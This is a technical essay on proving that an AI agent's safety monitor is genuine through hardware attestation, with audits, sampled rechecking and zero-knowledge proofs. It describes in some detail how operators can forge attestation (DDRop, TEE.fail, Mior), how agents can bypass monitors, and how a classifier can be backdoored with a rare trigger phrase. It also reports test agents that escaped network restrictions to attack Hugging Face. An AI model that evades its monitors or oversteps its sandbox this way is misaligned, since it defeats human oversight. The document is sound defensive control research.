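| Who checks | A chatbot's user | A user or regulator | The control device |
| Who might cheat | The agent's developer | The model's provider | The AI, or someone who tampers with the software |
| What the hashes cover | The wrapper and the guardrail code inside it | The enclave's software, the model and the test | The operating system, module and rules |
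| Evidence for outsiders | A report with each response | Public reports on the audit and a report with each response | None |
| What is left to trust | Amazon, outside model services and the guardrail's judgement | Amazon, the auditor's test and the likeness of $M_q$ to $M$ | The platform, the holders of the signing keys and the rules |

In the running example, Governable AI would be most useful on the gateway, which belongs to the person who wants protection. It would help little on the monitor's machine, where the operator controls the checks.

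The other two designs suit the monitor and would work well together. An audit in an enclave could test the classifier and publish the hash of its weights with the result. The gateway's owner could then require a report showing that the monitor had loaded weights with the same hash. This would close the gap that Jin and colleagues left by calling Llama Guard through an outside service. The owner should insist that the audit test the exact weights the monitor will use, not a smaller version.

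Both prototypes rely on Amazon to measure the software correctly. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating each step on several companies' hardware, so that users can choose which reports to believe. But each additional platform also receives a copy of the weights and the test questions, so a flaw in any platform could expose both.

An attestation could also cover what an agent does. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, a system for AI agents on supercomputers. AEGIS attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorized job. This would give the gateway's owner evidence about the agent's behaviour as well as the monitor's code, but someone would still have to set the right limits and make sure the system observed every action.

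## Broken hardware attestation and the alternatives

Every hardware check on the monitor's code relies on a private key inside a chip. A thief who copies that key can fill in every field of a report, including the auditor's reference value, the gateway's nonce and the public key of a program that always answers "allow", then sign it. The gateway can't distinguish this report from one that the chip signed, so the program can run on any computer, without a TEE.

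If the gateway accepts every genuine Intel processor, an attacker can forge a report with a key from any one of them. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted such a key from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date, and showed that it could sign reports for software running outside any TEE. They also passed off another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, so that a language-model application appeared to run with NVIDIA's protection when it had none.

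An attacker can also leave the key in the chip and get the chip to sign a false measurement. A list of accepted chips doesn't prevent this attack.

Researchers have demonstrated both kinds of forgery since September 2025:

| Attack | Made public | Access needed | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained or forged | Manufacturer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Physical, plus the host's software | Under $1,000 | An attestation key for SGX, Intel's older enclave technology | Outside the threat model |
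| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Physical, plus the host's software | About $50 | Access to SGX memory; on AMD, an altered virtual machine with a clean report | Outside the threat model |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical, plus the host's software | Under $1,000 | An Intel key that can sign any SGX or TDX report | Outside the threat model |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Brief physical access, plus the host's software | $159 | Protected TDX memory and a false measurement in a valid TDX report | Outside the threat model |
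| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse | May 2026 | The host's software only | None beyond the server | The root secret of an AMD Milan chip | AMD acknowledged MilanLaunchy and issued a security brief |
| Mior | November 2026 | The host's software only, on a server with a suitable add-in card | None beyond the server and card | Protected AMD memory and a false measurement in a valid AMD report | Firmware fixes, some still to come |

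### Attacks on the memory bus

The four physical attacks all use a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. They built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts.

WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on DDR4, an older generation of server memory, so an operator with newer machines could say they weren't affected. TEE.fail removed that defence within weeks by working on DDR5, which current servers use, but it only observed memory traffic. DDRop can also stop new data from reaching the memory. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) cites the researchers' claim that DDRop is the first such active attack on DDR5.

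These attacks exploit a compromise in the design of server processors. Intel's earlier enclaves for PCs encrypted data differently on every write and detected outdated data, but they protected no more than 512 MB of memory. To protect up to a terabyte, Intel switched to a simpler scheme, in which the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same bytes and the processor can't detect outdated data. The older scheme covered far too little memory for a monitor with 140 GB of weights.

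*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026) lists parts for an attack device that cost $159 per unit in batches of ten, excluding labour and research. Someone can install the device in minutes, and the rest of the attack runs in software. On Intel TDX, the researchers switched a protected virtual machine into debugging mode, read its memory and then restored the machine, without changing its attestation status. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, and the method worked only in TDX's default memory mode.

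The forged measurement also works in the stricter mode and is the more serious result for the gateway's owner. An operator could start a rigged monitor, replace its measurement with the approved monitor's, and get a valid report from the TDX system. The chip, firmware and signature would all be genuine. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports a more limited effect on AMD's SEV-SNP and says that a simple software patch isn't feasible on any of the affected systems.

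### Attacks through software alone

Someone who controls the host's software can attack AMD's chips without opening the case. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from AMD's Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP. AMD derives a chip's signing keys from this secret by repeated hashing. In simplified form, with $s_{255}$ as the root secret, the secret for firmware version $v$ is

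$s_v = H^{255-v}(s_{255})$

where $H^k$ means applying the hash function $k$ times. An attacker who breaks version 3 learns $s_3$ and can compute $s_2$ by hashing it once more. Getting $s_4$ would mean reversing the hash, so a firmware update should shut the attacker out.

With $s_{255}$, however, an attacker can compute the secret for every version, including versions that AMD hasn't released. The gateway's minimum firmware version then gives no protection on that chip, since the attacker can claim any version. The root secret is part of the hardware, so an update can't replace it. Shen and Qin told AMD about the first step of the attack in January 2026 and the second in April. They demonstrated the attack only on Milan. An owner with a choice should probably refuse reports from Milan chips.

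XCA's *Mior* (2026), the ETH Zurich researchers' project page, explains that the Mior attack leaves important memory protections switched off when the server starts. The attack doesn't extract a key. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the attacker must control the hypervisor and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server), along with an add-in device such as a graphics card. A server that runs an AI monitor probably already has such a device. In one test, the team read and changed a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In another, a malicious virtual machine presented a harmless one's measurement. The team tested only one recent processor, so the success rate on other models is unknown.

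AMD lists firmware dated 12 August 2026 against Mior, but planned to send server makers a further update only in December, a month after the attack became public. An earlier attack on the same part of the chip, called Fabricked, also forged reports through software alone. According to Tom's Hardware, it succeeded every time. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* gives the minimum firmware value that a verifier should require for each processor family. A gateway that enforces these values can exclude machines still open to Fabricked, but not those open to Mior, which is a separate flaw.

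An attacker may not need to forge a report. Researchers at ETH Zurich and Google used Skyfall, published in the same week as Mior, to recover a disk-encryption key from a protected test machine. An operator who recovered the monitor's private signing key this way could leave the approved monitor running and sign their own "allow" verdicts.

More flaws of this kind are likely. Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, counted over 200 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's announcements that November, including critical ones in Intel's TDX software. Some had no fix yet.

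### The dispute over physical access

Intel and AMD don't dispute that the physical attacks work, but they place them outside their *threat model*, the list of attacks that a product is supposed to resist. According to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), memory encryption is meant to protect against someone who removes the memory chips and reads them elsewhere, but not against someone who inserts a device into the running server.

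Excluding physical attacks is reasonable if the customer trusts the cloud company's guards but worries about its administrators and software. Protecting a whole server against someone with tools and time would take a tamper-resistant case, which would make every repair harder. AMD sometimes goes further than its threat model requires. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, it says that an attack needs physical access and is out of scope, but supplies fixes anyway.

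Schneier (2025) rejects the distinction in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Chuang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how people use the technology. Server TEEs rely on the data centre's operator for physical security, but many applications use them to avoid trusting that operator. One of their examples is BuilderNet, a part of the Ethereum blockchain system that handles millions of dollars a month. A dishonest operator could exploit it without detection.

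When the operator is the suspect, Schneier's objection is the stronger one for the gateway's owner. A vendor that calls an attack out of scope may never fix it, and the label makes the attack no harder for someone who owns the building. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update. But AMD's threat model explicitly treats a server's BIOS as untrusted, so it covers Mior, and AMD is obliged to provide a fix.

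### Cloud provider, AI developer or foreign state

Suppose an AI developer runs the monitor on a virtual machine rented from a large cloud provider. The developer can't touch the server and doesn't control its hypervisor or BIOS, so it can't carry out any of the six attacks there. The cloud provider can, but it may have little to gain from helping one customer cheat. Its employees might have other motives, and De Meulemeester and colleagues mention rogue technicians, tampering during delivery, and access that law enforcement compels. The owner also has to make sure that the report comes from the cloud, because a developer could extract a key from a server in its own office and use it to sign a report that looks the same.

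If the monitor sits in the AI developer's own data centre, the developer has everything the attacks require. A valid report is still useful evidence that the monitor hasn't been tampered with by an outside intruder, or by an employee who can change software but can't enter the server room. It is weak evidence that the company itself hasn't tampered with it. To cheat, the company would need a $159 device and a few people who keep quiet. The risk that one of them talks may deter the company more than the cryptography does.

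Unlike the operator, the AI agent couldn't install a circuit board without human help, but it might be able to use an attack like Mior if it gained full control of the host's software. Up-to-date firmware therefore matters more against the agent than against the operator.

The owner of a monitor in another state's data centre should assume that the operator can do all this and can also pay for laboratory work that academic researchers couldn't afford.

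### Vouching for the owner or location

Until chipmakers fix memory encryption in new hardware, the gateway can ask for evidence that the monitor's machine is somewhere the operator can't tamper with it. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes a certificate from the organisation that manages the machine:

1. The organisation reads the processor's unique identifier from an attestation report or from the chipmaker's certificate, after checking the chipmaker's signature.
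2. It signs a certificate containing that identifier and publishes it.
3. The gateway checks the monitor's attestation report in the usual way.
4. It then checks the organisation's signature and compares the identifier in the certificate with the one in the verified evidence.

A key from a server in the developer's office fails the last step. The chipmaker's certificate ties the key to that server's identifier, and the cloud provider never signed a certificate for that server.

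The additional check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests on Intel hardware, which is negligible for a gateway that checks a report once per connection. The organisation can also revoke its certificate without waiting for the chipmaker, for example when it sells the machine.

The certificate shows who registered the chip, but not where the chip is today or whether someone has opened the case. Sakurai excludes tampering before delivery and attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines. If the AI developer signs certificates for its own servers, the gateway's owner learns nothing useful from them, so someone independent of the developer has to sign them and control access to the machines.

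Chipmakers offer similar endorsements. AMD can issue a special signing key, but Sakurai notes that AMD intends this only for cloud companies. Shen and Qin add that AMD delivers this key through a channel protected by the chip's ordinary key, so the special key is no safer than the secrets they extracted. Other owners can use Intel's version, but it covers only Intel's TEEs.

Rezabek and colleagues use a second chip, the server's TPM, instead of a list. Their system ties an Intel TDX report to evidence from the TPM, whose certificate the cloud provider issued. The gateway can then confirm that the protected machine and the TPM are on the same server. They built the system on Google's cloud and proved its security in a formal model.

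The proof assumes that the cloud provider protects its servers. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider caught attacking its customers would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. That seems plausible for an ordinary commercial dispute, but less convincing when the provider's government orders the attack or when the provider also develops the AI system being monitored. The design also doesn't yet work on AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks the registers for measuring software after launch. According to Sakurai, getting the TPM's signature takes 300 to 550 milliseconds, but this happens only when a connection opens.

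### Two manufacturers and revocation

Requiring an "allow" from monitors on both Intel and AMD hardware helps less against a dishonest operator than against a dishonest chipmaker. Suppose each machine has a 5% chance of producing forged evidence. If the two risks are independent, the chance that both fail is

$0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$

or 0.25%. But if one operator runs both machines, the risks aren't independent. An operator willing to use DDRop on the Intel server would probably also be willing to use Mior on an unpatched AMD server, so the combined risk stays close to 5%. The owner should put the second monitor with a different operator, preferably in a different company's building. This roughly doubles the computing cost, and an outage at either site stops the agent.

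Revoking a stolen key works only after somebody discovers the theft. It may go unnoticed, because copying a key leaves the original in place and a careful operator would use the copy sparingly. Attestation keys change with firmware updates, so the gateway can raise its minimum version and force a thief with an Intel key to start again. But an operator who owns the server can extract the new key. With DDRop and Mior there is no stolen key to revoke, and the owner would have to reject the whole machine.

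### Running the monitor on the owner's machine

If the gateway's owner runs the monitor, there is no separate operator, and the owner can hash and start the approved files personally. The GPUs for an eight-billion-parameter monitor would still cost about $1,040 a day, without the extra cost of confidential mode. At the GPU speed Schnabl and colleagues measured, the work would take about 50 GPUs, though a classifier that mostly reads text and writes a single word should need far fewer.

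For a company that already runs its own gateway, this is often the best solution. It fails if the monitor's developer won't hand over the weights. It also doesn't help a user, auditor or regulator who wants to know what someone else's monitor decided. The owner still has to prevent the agent from accessing the machine.

### Recomputing a sample of verdicts

The owner can leave the monitor with the operator and check some of its work. After receiving a signed verdict, the gateway decides at random whether to send the same action to a second copy of the monitor on a machine that the owner trusts. The operator mustn't be able to predict the choice. If a fraction $q$ of verdicts gets this check and a fraction $f$ of all verdicts is wrong, the chance of catching at least one wrong verdict in $N$ actions is

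$P = 1 - (1 - qf)^N$

Suppose the approved monitor would block 1% of actions, and the operator replaces it with a program that always answers "allow". If the owner rechecks 1% of actions, they have a 99% chance of noticing within about 46,000 actions, or 77 minutes. The signed "allow" verdict is then evidence against the operator. The extra computing costs about $10 a day, provided the owner can rent a GPU only when needed.

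By that time, though, the gateway has executed about 460 actions that the real monitor would have blocked. A rigged monitor that approves one particular action has only a 1% chance of being caught. The owner can reduce this danger by rechecking every database deletion or large payment before the gateway executes it, and rechecking only a sample of the other actions.

Honest copies of a language model can also disagree slightly, because different GPUs round numbers in a different order. If one copy gives an action a risk score of 0.499 and the other gives 0.501, a threshold of 0.5 produces opposite verdicts from a harmless difference. The monitor should sign its score as well as its verdict, so the owner can ignore tiny differences and investigate large ones. An operator could still exploit this tolerance for actions close to the threshold.

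### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets the operator prove that a particular model produced a verdict without revealing the weights. The operator first publishes a commitment $C$ to the weights $W$, which works somewhat like a digest. For an input $x$ and output $y$, the proof $\pi$ then shows that

$\exists W: \ C = \mathrm{Commit}(W) \ \text{and} \ y = f_W(x)$

where $f_W$ is the model's calculation with those weights. Producing a convincing proof for a different output is infeasible, whatever hardware the operator uses, so nobody has to trust a chipmaker.

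Generating a proof takes too long. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues reported that their system, zkLLM, took just under 15 minutes on a single GPU to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter language model. The proof was smaller than 200 KB. Newer systems may be faster, but the gateway needs an answer in a tenth of a second. Proving ten verdicts a second at zkLLM's speed would take about 9,000 GPUs, costing about $324,000 a day at an assumed $1.50 per GPU-hour, and each verdict would still arrive about 15 minutes late.

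Proving a random 1% of the verdicts afterwards would take 90 GPUs and cost about $3,240 a day, while recomputing the same sample with the smaller model would cost about $10. The extra cost makes sense only if the operator won't show the weights to anyone, including an independent auditor. The proof must also cover the system prompt and the code that turns the model's output into a verdict, or the operator could change those instead.

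### Sealed and inspected hardware

The owner can also make physical tampering visible. An inspector could examine the server, watch the approved software start, and close the case with seals that break when someone opens it. More complex enclosures detect an intrusion and erase the keys inside, as some hardware security modules already do. A GPU server is harder to enclose because it gives off a lot of heat and needs repairs.

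The price depends mostly on labor. One inspector on site around the clock at an assumed $50 an hour costs $1,200 a day, slightly more than the running example's GPU bill. But a single inspector could watch hundreds of servers, and occasional visits would cost much less. Predictable visits would let the operator remove a device beforehand. A seal doesn't stop software attacks, so the owner still has to require current firmware.

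### When states distrust each other's chips

Two governments that agree to monitor each other's AI systems can't rely on commercial reputation. Scher and Thiergart consider TEEs a promising way to evaluate a model without exposing it, but warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. Later attacks support that warning, because academic teams carried out most of them with less than $1,000 of equipment.

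Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately to count chips and install cameras that show whether any leave. The two sides could also repeat part of each other's declared computing work, which is the same idea as recomputing a sample of verdicts. They would need a data centre that both trust to keep the details secret, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

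Another proposal puts a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They expected most of the other methods to need years of research. Interviews and whistleblower protections need no new hardware and could expose a rigged monitor that passes every technical check.

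The monitor's location is a further problem. If it runs in the inspecting state, the other side has to reveal every action its agents take. If it runs in the inspected state, the inspecting state has to trust a machine it doesn't control. A sealed server that both states have inspected is a possible compromise. Engineers from both sides could choose its parts at random from a larger batch, send some of the remaining parts to their own laboratories, and hash the monitor's files together.

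The server would then generate its key pair in front of both sides, and each would take home a copy of the public key. Neither would need a chipmaker's certificate to know that the key belonged to that server. They could trust later signatures as long as nobody had defeated the seals or cameras or compromised the server's software.

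## What an intact monitor can still get wrong

A harmful action can go through if it never reaches the monitor or if the monitor misjudges it. This can happen even when every check described so far succeeds, meaning that the operator runs exactly the version the auditor approved, nobody has broken into the hardware, and the gateway receives fresh, correctly signed verdicts.

Let $c$ be the share of harmful actions that reach the monitor, and $r$ the share of those that it blocks. The monitor then stops a share $c \times r$ of all harmful actions. For $r$, take 0.54, the recall of the Llama Guard classifier in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. That figure comes from chat messages, so it is only a stand-in for database writes and shell commands. If $c$ is 0.9, which is also an assumption, the result is

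$0.9 \times 0.54 = 0.486$

or about 49%. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, 100 never reach the monitor, 414 reach it and get an "allow", and 486 get a "block". Other values give very different results:

| Situation | $c$ | $r$ | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.9 | 0.54 | 49% |
| Every action reaches the monitor | 1 | 0.54 | 54% |
| The owner installs a much better classifier | 0.9 | 0.9 | 81% |
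| The agent avoids the monitor half the time | 0.5 | 0.54 | 27% |
| The operator runs a program that always answers "allow" | 0.9 | 0 | 0% |

Attestation protects against the last situation but doesn't raise $c$ or $r$ for the approved monitor. A second classifier might raise $r$. If the two classifiers erred independently and either could block an action, together they would catch about 79% of the harmful actions that reached them. But classifiers trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

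### Actions that never reach the monitor

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test environment restricted direct network access, but OpenAI reports that the agents used indirect network paths and previously unknown flaws in supporting software. OpenAI ran the automatic reviewer from its products on some of the recorded sessions only after the attack, and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI has since increased its monitoring of agents in training, including their written reasoning and tool use.

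An average value of $c$ can therefore be misleading. An agent's ordinary mistakes will usually go through the gateway like its other actions, but an agent looking for a way around a restriction may find a route that the gateway's owner doesn't know about.

The best evidence of full coverage comes from the services that carry out the actions. If the database accepts only the gateway's credentials, the agent can't write to it any other way. The owner can test this by trying to connect from the agent's machine with every other credential the agent might find there. The agent's machine should also be able to reach only the gateway. Even servers for software packages and logs should be blocked, because any service that forwards requests could provide a way out. After the attack, OpenAI initially blocked all outbound network access for the type of workload involved.

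The owner can also compare the gateway's records with those of the services. Suppose the gateway executes 850,000 actions in a day, but the database, the email server and the other services together record 850,120. Then at least 120 actions came from somewhere else. This comparison works only for services that keep records and that the owner knows about.

One verdict can also cover actions the monitor hasn't seen. If the agent asks to run a script, the monitor may receive only the command that starts it, even if the script will make hundreds of requests. The gateway should either send the script's contents to the monitor or make the script send each request through the gateway separately.

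Coverage can also get worse over time. OpenAI observes that security gaps often result from several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks, and recommends using AI agents to test the restrictions continuously. Attestation can help a little, because the agent's machine can prove that it loaded the approved network rules, but someone still has to check that those rules don't leave a gap.

### Attaching an audit or a property to a digest

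A digest identifies one version of a program but contains no information about how it behaves. Fixing a typo in a comment changes the digest completely, and so does raising the monitor's threshold from 0.5 to 0.99. To learn anything about the program's behaviour, the gateway's owner needs somebody to examine that version and link the findings to its digest.

Trusted Computing Group argues that a software hash is meaningful only if the software has undergone something like an audit. Since nobody can audit every piece of software, it suggests that vendors either undergo a single audit that all their customers can rely on or publish their programs for anyone to inspect. Customers can more easily afford a thorough audit if they share the cost, but a shared audit makes them all depend on the same auditor's competence and honesty.

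Another idea is to attest a program's properties instead of its exact version. Sadeghi and Stüble proposed this in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (2004) because they worried that companies could use digests to shut out computers running Linux, and that every security patch would produce an unfamiliar digest. In their proposal, a trusted third party examines each configuration and certifies that it has a certain property, such as keeping programs strictly separate. Whoever checks the machine learns only that it has the property.

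The gateway could then require the property "blocks any database deletion that the user didn't request", and the developer could release new versions without sending the owner each new digest. But Sadeghi and Stüble didn't explain how the third party would establish a property, and they thought determining a configuration's properties was difficult in practice, if not impossible.

For the longer term, they hoped for help from *proof-carrying code*, in which a developer attaches a mathematical proof to a program and the recipient's computer checks it. The recipient doesn't have to trust the developer, but *Attestable Audit* points out that the recipient needs the program itself, and that the proof can cover only properties that formal logic can express, such as never reading outside the program's own memory. A proof can't cover whether an email is harmful, because nobody has formally defined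 that.

*Attestable Audit* replaces the third party with two programs that run in TEEs:

1. A build program compiles the monitor's source code. Its report contains the digest of the source, $h_S$, the digest of the build settings, $h_B$, and the measurement of the compiled monitor, $m$.
2. An audit program examines the same source code. Its report contains $h_S$, $h_B$, the audit's settings and the result.
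3. The gateway's verifier checks that $h_S$ and $h_B$ are the same in both reports, and that $m$ matches the measurement in the running monitor's own report.

The owner then knows that the running monitor came from source code that produced this audit result, even though the developer never showed anyone the source. The prototype covers only the second step, running a security scanner on a Python script inside an Intel SGX enclave and signing the findings.

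The result still needs careful interpretation. A fuzzer, for example, feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, and a clean result means only that it found no failure during that run. The developer can also run many audits and publish only the favourable ones. Suppose a bad monitor has a 5% chance of passing a somewhat random test. A developer who submits 50 slightly different versions has a good chance of getting at least one of them through, assuming the results are independent:

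$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$

The paper advises relying parties to specify the audits they require instead of accepting whatever the developer presents. This doesn't prevent repeated attempts at the required audit, so the owner should also insist that the audit program record every attempt in a transparency log.

For language models, the PAL\*M system by Chantasantitam and colleagues defines a property as a relationship between an operation, its inputs and its outputs. For a test, the relationship is

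$s = \mathrm{Eval}(M, T, D)$

where $s$ is the score, $M$ the model, $T$ the program that splits text into tokens and $D$ the set of test questions. The attestation report covers the hashes of all four, along with evidence about the GPU.

Large datasets may have to stay on a disk that the operator controls, so the operator could change a record after PAL\*M has hashed it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record $d_i$ together with its position $i$ when the program reads it, and multiplies the results:

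$h_D = \prod_i h(d_i, i) \bmod q$

where $q$ is a large prime number. As with Sentry's sums, the reading order doesn't affect $h_D$, but a changed or misplaced record does. In a test of Llama-3.1-8B on the MMLU questions, the whole process took 8.78 minutes instead of 7.80 with the questions on disk, and 7.93 instead of 7.73 with the questions in protected memory.

Chantasantitam and colleagues used an automated proof tool to confirm that an attacker can't forge or replay this evidence. The proof assumes that Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware works as intended, and it doesn't cover physical attacks. The evidence shows that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. The score could still be poor or the test irrelevant, so the owner has to decide which test to require and what score is good enough. Even a test that looks sound can reward the wrong thing. In *BenchShield*, Zheng,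 Di and colleagues (2026) found that an isolated, unaltered checker gave full marks for copied answers.

### Why a learned classifier is hard to audit

An auditor can learn a lot about an ordinary program by reading its code. But in a classifier built on a language model, most of the code only multiplies large tables of numbers, and it's the same whether the classifier blocks dangerous actions or lets them through. The difference is in the weights, and nobody can tell by reading eight billion numbers which database deletions the classifier will allow.

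The auditor therefore has to test the classifier on examples. Suppose it blocks all 1,000 harmful actions in a test. If its true miss rate were $q$, the chance of this perfect result would be

$(1 - q)^{1000}$

which is still about 5% when $q$ is 0.003. A perfect score is therefore compatible with a miss rate of 0.3%. If 1% of the agent's 864,000 daily actions were harmful, the monitor could still allow about 26 of them a day.

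Even this estimate assumes that the test resembles the agent's real work. A classifier that handles English commands well might do badly on commands with comments in another language. A dishonest developer could also train the classifier to allow any action that contains a rare phrase, and a random test would almost certainly miss this. The digest would match in both cases, because the file already had the weakness when the auditor approved it.

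Jin and colleagues warn that people can also craft inputs that mislead a guardrail. They expect researchers to use shared benchmarks and adversarial testing to work out which guardrails are good enough, since most users can't judge this from the code.

### Unaltered code with a flaw

The code around the classifier can have bugs too. Suppose the approved monitor returns "allow" whenever the classifier takes too long, because its developer wanted to avoid delays. Any action that slows the classifier down enough will then go through. Nobody has altered any files or memory, so even the continuous measurements described earlier would not detect the problem.

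A more serious bug could let an intruder take over the running monitor, and the launch measurement wouldn't show it. Sadeghi and Stüble considered this kind of tampering hard to prevent with the operating systems of 2004 and recommended much smaller ones. An auditor is more likely to find the flaws when there is less code, but a monitor that needs Linux, Python, GPU drivers and a language model will always have a lot of it.

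A monitor with an undiscovered bug passes every attestation check. In the attack on Hugging Face, the flaws in the supporting software were previously unknown, so checking its version against a list of known flaws wouldn't have helped. Attestation becomes much more useful once someone has found and fixed a flaw, because the gateway can then reject any monitor that hasn't received the update. The Trusted Computing Group describes software security as a continuous cycle of finding bugs, fixing them and confirming the fixes.

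### Who checks the verifier?

An attacker who can't alter the monitor may attack the programs that check it. A rigged verifier could accept every attestation report. Someone who can edit the reference values could add the digest of a rigged monitor, and someone who controls the gateway could ignore every "block". A verifier must also be able to enforce its decisions. As the Trusted Computing Group notes, results sent to a log nobody reads have no effect on security.

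The owner could use a second verifier to attest the first, but would then need a third to attest the second. *Attestable Audit* has the same problem with its build and audit programs. If outsiders can't inspect these programs and compute their measurements themselves, they have to trust whoever supplies the measurements. Cryptography can't end this regress, so the owner has to choose something to trust without checking it further.

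The owner can run a small verifier on their own machine. A program that only checks signatures and compares digests can be short enough for one person to read. The owner still has to assume that the reader didn't miss a flaw and that the compiler and the machine work correctly.

Using several independent verifiers makes the gateway less dependent on any one. Suppose it uses three, each with a 1% chance of accepting a bad report and a 1% chance of being offline. If the gateway requires all three to approve, the chance of accepting a bad report is one in a million, but the gateway stops about 3% of the time. If it requires any two, the chance of accepting a bad report and the chance of stopping are each about 0.03%. These figures assume that the verifiers fail independently. If all three used Intel's library for checking TDX reports, the flaw that Intel fixed in August 2026 would have affected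 all of them.

The owner can also rely on an auditor, who could keep the key that signs the approved list on an offline device and read each digest on the device's own screen before signing. Malware on the gateway's network then couldn't add a digest without the auditor's help. This assumes that the auditor compares all 64 characters, knows where the digest came from and won't give in to bribes or threats. Requiring a second person's signature gives some protection against a dishonest or careless auditor, but it delays urgent updates.

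The verifier must not produce too many false alarms. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a single wrong result could condemn AI hardware worth millions. If false alarms stopped the gateway every week, its staff would probably add a way to override the verifier, and an attacker could then use the override.

### What attestation still adds

Test results are useful only if the operator runs the version that the auditor tested. Let $p$ be the chance that the operator has secretly replaced the monitor with a program that always answers "allow". The expected share of harmful actions stopped is then

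$(1 - p) \times c \times r$

If $p$ is 20%, the 49% falls to 39%. Attestation reduces $p$, though not to zero if the operator can attack the hardware. The formula also gives a rough idea of what to fix first. With $c$ at 0.9, ruling out substitution helps more than perfect coverage whenever $p$ is above 10%. An owner who trusts the operator should probably work on coverage and the classifier first.

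Attestation also lets customers check that the approved monitor is running, instead of taking a company's word for it when the company says that an independent monitor reviews every action. Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that any number of verifiers can check the same evidence if they have the device's public key. A regulator and a customer can therefore each check the monitor's version without visiting the data centre or relying on each other.

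Attestation also reduces auditors' work. An auditor who wants to know which monitor ran during the past year can examine one version thoroughly and use the archived reports to check when the operator started it, instead of having to inspect the operator's machine repeatedly and without warning. An auditor with 20 days for the job could then spend most of them testing the classifier and looking for ways around the gateway.
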